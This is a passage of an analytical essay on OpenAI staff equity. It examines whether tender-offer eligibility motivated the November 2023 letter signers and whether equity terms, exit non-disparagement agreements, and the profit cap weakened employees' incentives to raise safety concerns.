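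If the two-year holding rule applied to the Thrive sale, only people who had received units by about the end of 2021 could take part. OpenAI's headcount at that point is uncertain, but the for-profit arm had about 100 people in March 2019 and OpenAI had about 400 in early 2023. Assuming steady growth between those dates gives a rough estimate of 260 to 300 people in late 2021. Even if none of them had left by November 2023, about 450 to 490 of the 747 signers (60% to 65%) would have joined too late to sell.

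The terms of the Thrive sale are not public, so a more cautious estimate does not rely on the two-year rule. OpenAI grew from about 400 employees in early 2023 to 770 in November, so at least 370 of the November staff had been there less than a year. Under the standard terms, none of their units had vested yet.

Only 23 employees did not sign. It is unclear who they were, but they were too few to affect the signing rates much. The table shows the lowest possible rate for each group, calculated as if all 23 belonged to it.

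| Employees able to sell | Employees unable to sell | Lowest possible rate among those able | Lowest possible rate among those unable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 370 | 94% | 94% |
| 260 | 510 | 91% | 95% |

So at least 94% of the people who could not sell signed the letter. They made up between 46% and about two-thirds of all signers, and cash from this sale cannot have been their direct motive.

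Employees who could not yet sell still had a stake in OpenAI's value. Someone who joined in the spring of 2023 with a $2 million grant, priced at the $27 billion valuation, would have held units worth more than $6 million at $86 billion, all of them unvested. If OpenAI had collapsed, that employee would have lost the whole amount. The Thrive sale also mattered to these employees, because completing it would confirm the new price and make later sales more likely. The headcount test therefore counts against the claim that most signers were protecting an imminent payout, but not against the broader claim that they were protecting their equity.

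The most useful record would be a timestamped list of signatures, matched to the signers' grant dates and vested holdings. Nearly everyone eventually signed, so the order is more informative than the total. The imminent payout probably mattered a good deal if employees with a lot to sell signed hours before colleagues of similar seniority who had nothing to sell, but probably did not if employees hired in 2023 signed just as quickly.

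## Whether equity weakened staff incentives on safety

OpenAI's equity terms almost certainly kept some former employees quiet before May 2024, because those who refused to promise not to criticize the company when they left risked losing units they had already earned. There is much less evidence that owning equity made current staff less careful about safety.

In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman proposed to Musk an AI lab that would pay researchers a competitive salary and give them equity in Y Combinator. Their financial upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build, which should eliminate some of the conflict". Musk replied "Agree on all", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Y Combinator had stakes in many start-ups, so a researcher who held up a release over a safety problem would have lost little or nothing. By November Musk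 had changed his mind, writing that Y Combinator stock combined with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives".

The value of the units that OpenAI introduced in 2019 depended on the profits from what researchers built, which was the opposite of what Altman had proposed. Critics can argue that the units might have discouraged staff from acting on safety concerns because employees' wealth rose with the company's valuation, OpenAI decided who could sell, and employees could lose vested units by leaving.

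If an employee holds $5 million of equity and delaying a release would lower OpenAI's valuation by 2%, the delay would cost that employee $100,000. Colleagues with similar holdings would lose as much, and in a meeting their losses may discourage the employee from arguing for the delay more than the employee's own loss would. OpenAI recognized the conflict in 2019 when it limited directors' financial stakes, but it had no such rule for the staff who train and test the models. There is no public record of an employee dropping a safety objection to protect the value of their equity. The evidence is much stronger for the incentives tied to leaving the company and selling equity.

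### What departing employees had to sign

Under the operating agreement of Aestas, LLC, a departing employee had 60 days to sign a general release, a document giving up legal claims against the company. Otherwise OpenAI would cancel all their units, including vested ones. The release only had to be in a form "acceptable to the Company", so employees agreed to this condition without knowing what they would have to sign.

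When someone resigned, OpenAI sent a letter repeating the 60-day deadline. In 2024, the letter came with a release that waived legal claims, including claims over retaliation for whistleblowing. The release also had a non-disparagement clause with no end date, which barred derogatory statements to any third party if they were reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. Departing employees had to keep the terms secret, and OpenAI could take back their equity if it established a breach. In return, they received only the right to keep units that had already vested.

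Kelsey Piper exposed these terms in Vox on May 17, 2024, writing that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it (quoted in Willison 2024). Her second report, based on leaked documents, described two cases in which the paperwork expired after seven days, although the contract allowed 60, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. According to Vox, most former employees gave in. When one refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI instead threatened to bar him from future tender offers unless he signed, which would have let him keep his units but not turn them into cash.

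Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI's leaders would handle advanced AI responsibly, was apparently the first to refuse openly. He later said the units he risked losing made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The threat did not work on everyone, but his case shows how much OpenAI was asking people to give up to keep the right to criticize it.

Altman apologized the day after Piper's first report. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. However, in April 2023 he had signed the Aestas agreement, which contained it, though his signature does not prove that he had read the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. The provision could discourage criticism whether or not Altman had read it.

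On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it was also releasing most of them from their non-disparagement clauses, except where the clause was mutual and OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. The 2024 release partly supports the first allegation, because it waived any money an agency might recover on the employee's behalf. But it also expressly allowed people to inform any state or federal agency, so a consent requirement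 would have to be in another agreement. That exception was of limited use for safety concerns, which often involve conduct that breaks no law.

### Former employees' access to share sales

OpenAI could still put pressure on former employees through its control of tender offers. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that former staff typically sold months after current staff. In at least two offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees. OpenAI was aiming for roughly one offer a year, so a former employee with $10 million of units would have needed about five years to sell what a current employee could sell in one offer.

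People who had joined competitors could not take part in the official tender offers, though they could sell in separate transactions that OpenAI arranged. OpenAI said it had to share certain information with everyone in a tender offer, which had included unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft. This concern is reasonable, but the rule also made it riskier for safety researchers to move to another lab.

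OpenAI told CNBC that all "eligible" former employees had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. But under its exit papers, people who refused to sign were ineligible. One former employee wrote to the company that he and others needed more answers before they could "feel safe from retaliation" through their vested equity. Some also worried about OpenAI's right to buy back units at fair market value, because they had reported that value to the tax authorities as $0 when they received the units. Units worth $0 when granted could be worth more years later, and OpenAI said it had never forced a sale for $0.

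Later that month OpenAI gave current and former staff the same sales limit, let people working at competitors take part and promised not to force buybacks, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Current employees kept priority if holders wanted to sell more than investors would buy. Former staff took part in the SoftBank sale in late 2024 and in the August 2026 buyback, so OpenAI seems to have broadly kept its promise. However, it still decides when to hold a sale, and people with a lot of unsold stock may not want to antagonize it.

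### The case that equity helped

Equity may also have improved safety at OpenAI by attracting people who care about safety. Experienced AI researchers can earn very large sums elsewhere, and a lab that paid its safety staff only a salary would probably lose many of them to competitors or to better-paid work on its own products. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how many safety researchers would have turned OpenAI down without equity.

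Wealth can also make people more independent. Someone who has sold $10 million of units can afford to resign, work for a nonprofit or spend a year criticizing a former employer. Until the sale, though, those units are a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Equity may therefore discourage dissent for several years, until employees can sell, and make it easier afterward. The two-year holding period and infrequent sales lengthened that wait.

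After the October 2025 sale, several sellers put remaining shares into donor-advised funds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. These charitable accounts give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them recommend grants later. Donors no longer gain personally if those shares rise, which reduces their financial conflict of interest. It is unclear how much of the money will go to AI safety. OpenAI also had some control over giving. In 2024 it told staff that future "donation rounds", in which they could give away vested equity, would probably be open only to current employees.

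Some equity holders have spoken against their own financial interests, which is the best evidence that equity does not silence everyone. In April 2025, 12 former employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They included Kokotajlo and Rosie Campbell, who had signed the 2023 staff letter. In a separate declaration, Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had lied to employees about what he knew about the exit agreements, according to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. Goldman (2025) also reported that nine former employees joined an open letter that month asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in the restructuring.

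Markov spoke out even though, by his own account, he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. But he had moved to Anthropic, so he may also have had a financial interest in a competitor. The other 11 did not disclose in Goldman's article how much OpenAI equity they held. All 12 had already left OpenAI, and they spoke almost a year after it dropped its threat to cancel units. Under the old terms, Markov might have lost his equity for making his declaration. The brief is therefore consistent with the view that some people will speak despite a large financial stake, and also with the view that more may do so when the company cannot take that stake away.

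### The July 2026 appeal

Current employees have also called publicly for caution. On July 28, 2026, staff at several leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list of signers from that day has 1,134 names, including 330 from OpenAI (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By early August there were 1,324 signers (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

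OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed, as did Joshua Achiam. Two months earlier, Musk's lawyers had raised Achiam's stake of more than $10 million in court as a financial interest. Holding valuable equity did not stop senior staff from saying that the world might need to slow AI development.

But signing the appeal carried little risk. OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman said the company's researchers had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) notes that the signers did not ask any company to slow down immediately. A slowdown by all the companies together should also worry OpenAI's stockholders less than one by OpenAI alone, because OpenAI would not fall behind its competitors. A better test of equity's effect would be a public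 call by OpenAI staff to delay a profitable model when the company's leaders oppose a delay.

The share of employees who signed the open letter is weak evidence of how equity affected safety incentives. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* cites 3.3% at OpenAI and 9.8% at Anthropic. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, where OpenAI's figure of 10,473 may be too high. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, which probably encouraged his employees to sign. Anthropic's staff hold equity too, so comparing the two companies cannot isolate its effect.

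### Did the profit cap make staff more cautious?

In principle, a cap on returns should make people less eager to pursue profit regardless of the consequences. Suppose an employee received units at $100 each with a tenfold cap, so each unit could pay at most $1,000. Suppose also that OpenAI is considering a decision that is equally likely to double or halve the uncapped price.

| Price of a unit today | Average payoff after the decision, with the cap | Average payoff after the decision, without it |
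|---|---|---|
| $200 | $250 | $250 |
| $900 | $725 | $1,125 |

At $200 the cap makes no difference, and the employee gains on average from taking the risk. At $900 the employee loses $175 on average with the cap but gains $225 without it. A cap can therefore make staff more cautious, but only once the value of their equity is close to it.

Critics of the cap argued in late 2023 that it encouraged short-term thinking instead. An employee whose units are worth $900 can gain at most another 11%, so the obvious choice is to sell at the next opportunity. After selling, the employee has no financial reason to care about OpenAI's long-term value, including the damage a serious accident might do to it. But someone who has sold everything also has no financial reason to rush a release. Which effect matters more depends on whether caution helps or hurts the company's value in the long run.

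The cap probably had little influence on most employees. OpenAI was hiring quickly, and each new grant started at a recent price, which left it plenty of room to rise before reaching the cap. Only long-serving staff are likely to have come near their caps before investors began to expect the conversion.

The conversion to stock in October 2025 removed whatever restraint the cap provided, which strengthened employees' interest in a high valuation. It also gave long-serving employees a reason to keep their equity, and perhaps to care more about OpenAI's long-term reputation. If OpenAI goes public, it will lose much of its power to punish critics through their equity, which may make employees freer to speak.

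### Evidence from other companies

Research on corporate fraud suggests that equity can discourage employees from reporting wrongdoing. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees while misreporting their finances than they did in other years, and more than companies that had not misreported. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

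This pattern fits the idea that options give employees a reason to stay silent, since exposing the fraud would lower the stock price and the value of their options. But the companies did not grant options at random. A company with an inflated stock price may be especially inclined to pay people in options, and employees who are optimistic about their company may be more willing to accept options and slower to suspect fraud.

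Money can also encourage employees to report wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Financial incentives therefore seem to affect whether employees report fraud, although health care differs from other industries in other ways.

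Fraud cases are an imperfect comparison for OpenAI. Fraud is illegal and a regulator can investigate it, whereas disputes about AI safety are often about uncertain future risks on which well-informed colleagues disagree. An employee who stays silent may think the model is safe. But the pressure to stay silent was probably stronger at OpenAI in one respect, because employees of a listed company can usually sell their vested stock before they speak out, while OpenAI's staff had to wait for the company to hold a sale.

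### What would settle the question

A useful test would compare people in similar jobs with large and small unsold holdings. If equity weakens incentives on safety, the larger holders should raise fewer internal objections, especially before a funding round or share sale. If equity mainly attracts committed people, the larger holders should object about as often as the smaller ones, or might object more. Comparing employees before and after they sold their equity would not be enough, because both sides expect people with cash to speak more freely.

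OpenAI's exit records could show how much the old agreements mattered. If former employees who signed them became much more critical after May 2024, while those who left without signing did not, the agreements had probably silenced the signers. On the other side of the argument, recruitment records would show how many safety researchers turned down offers because of pay and whether larger equity grants changed their minds.
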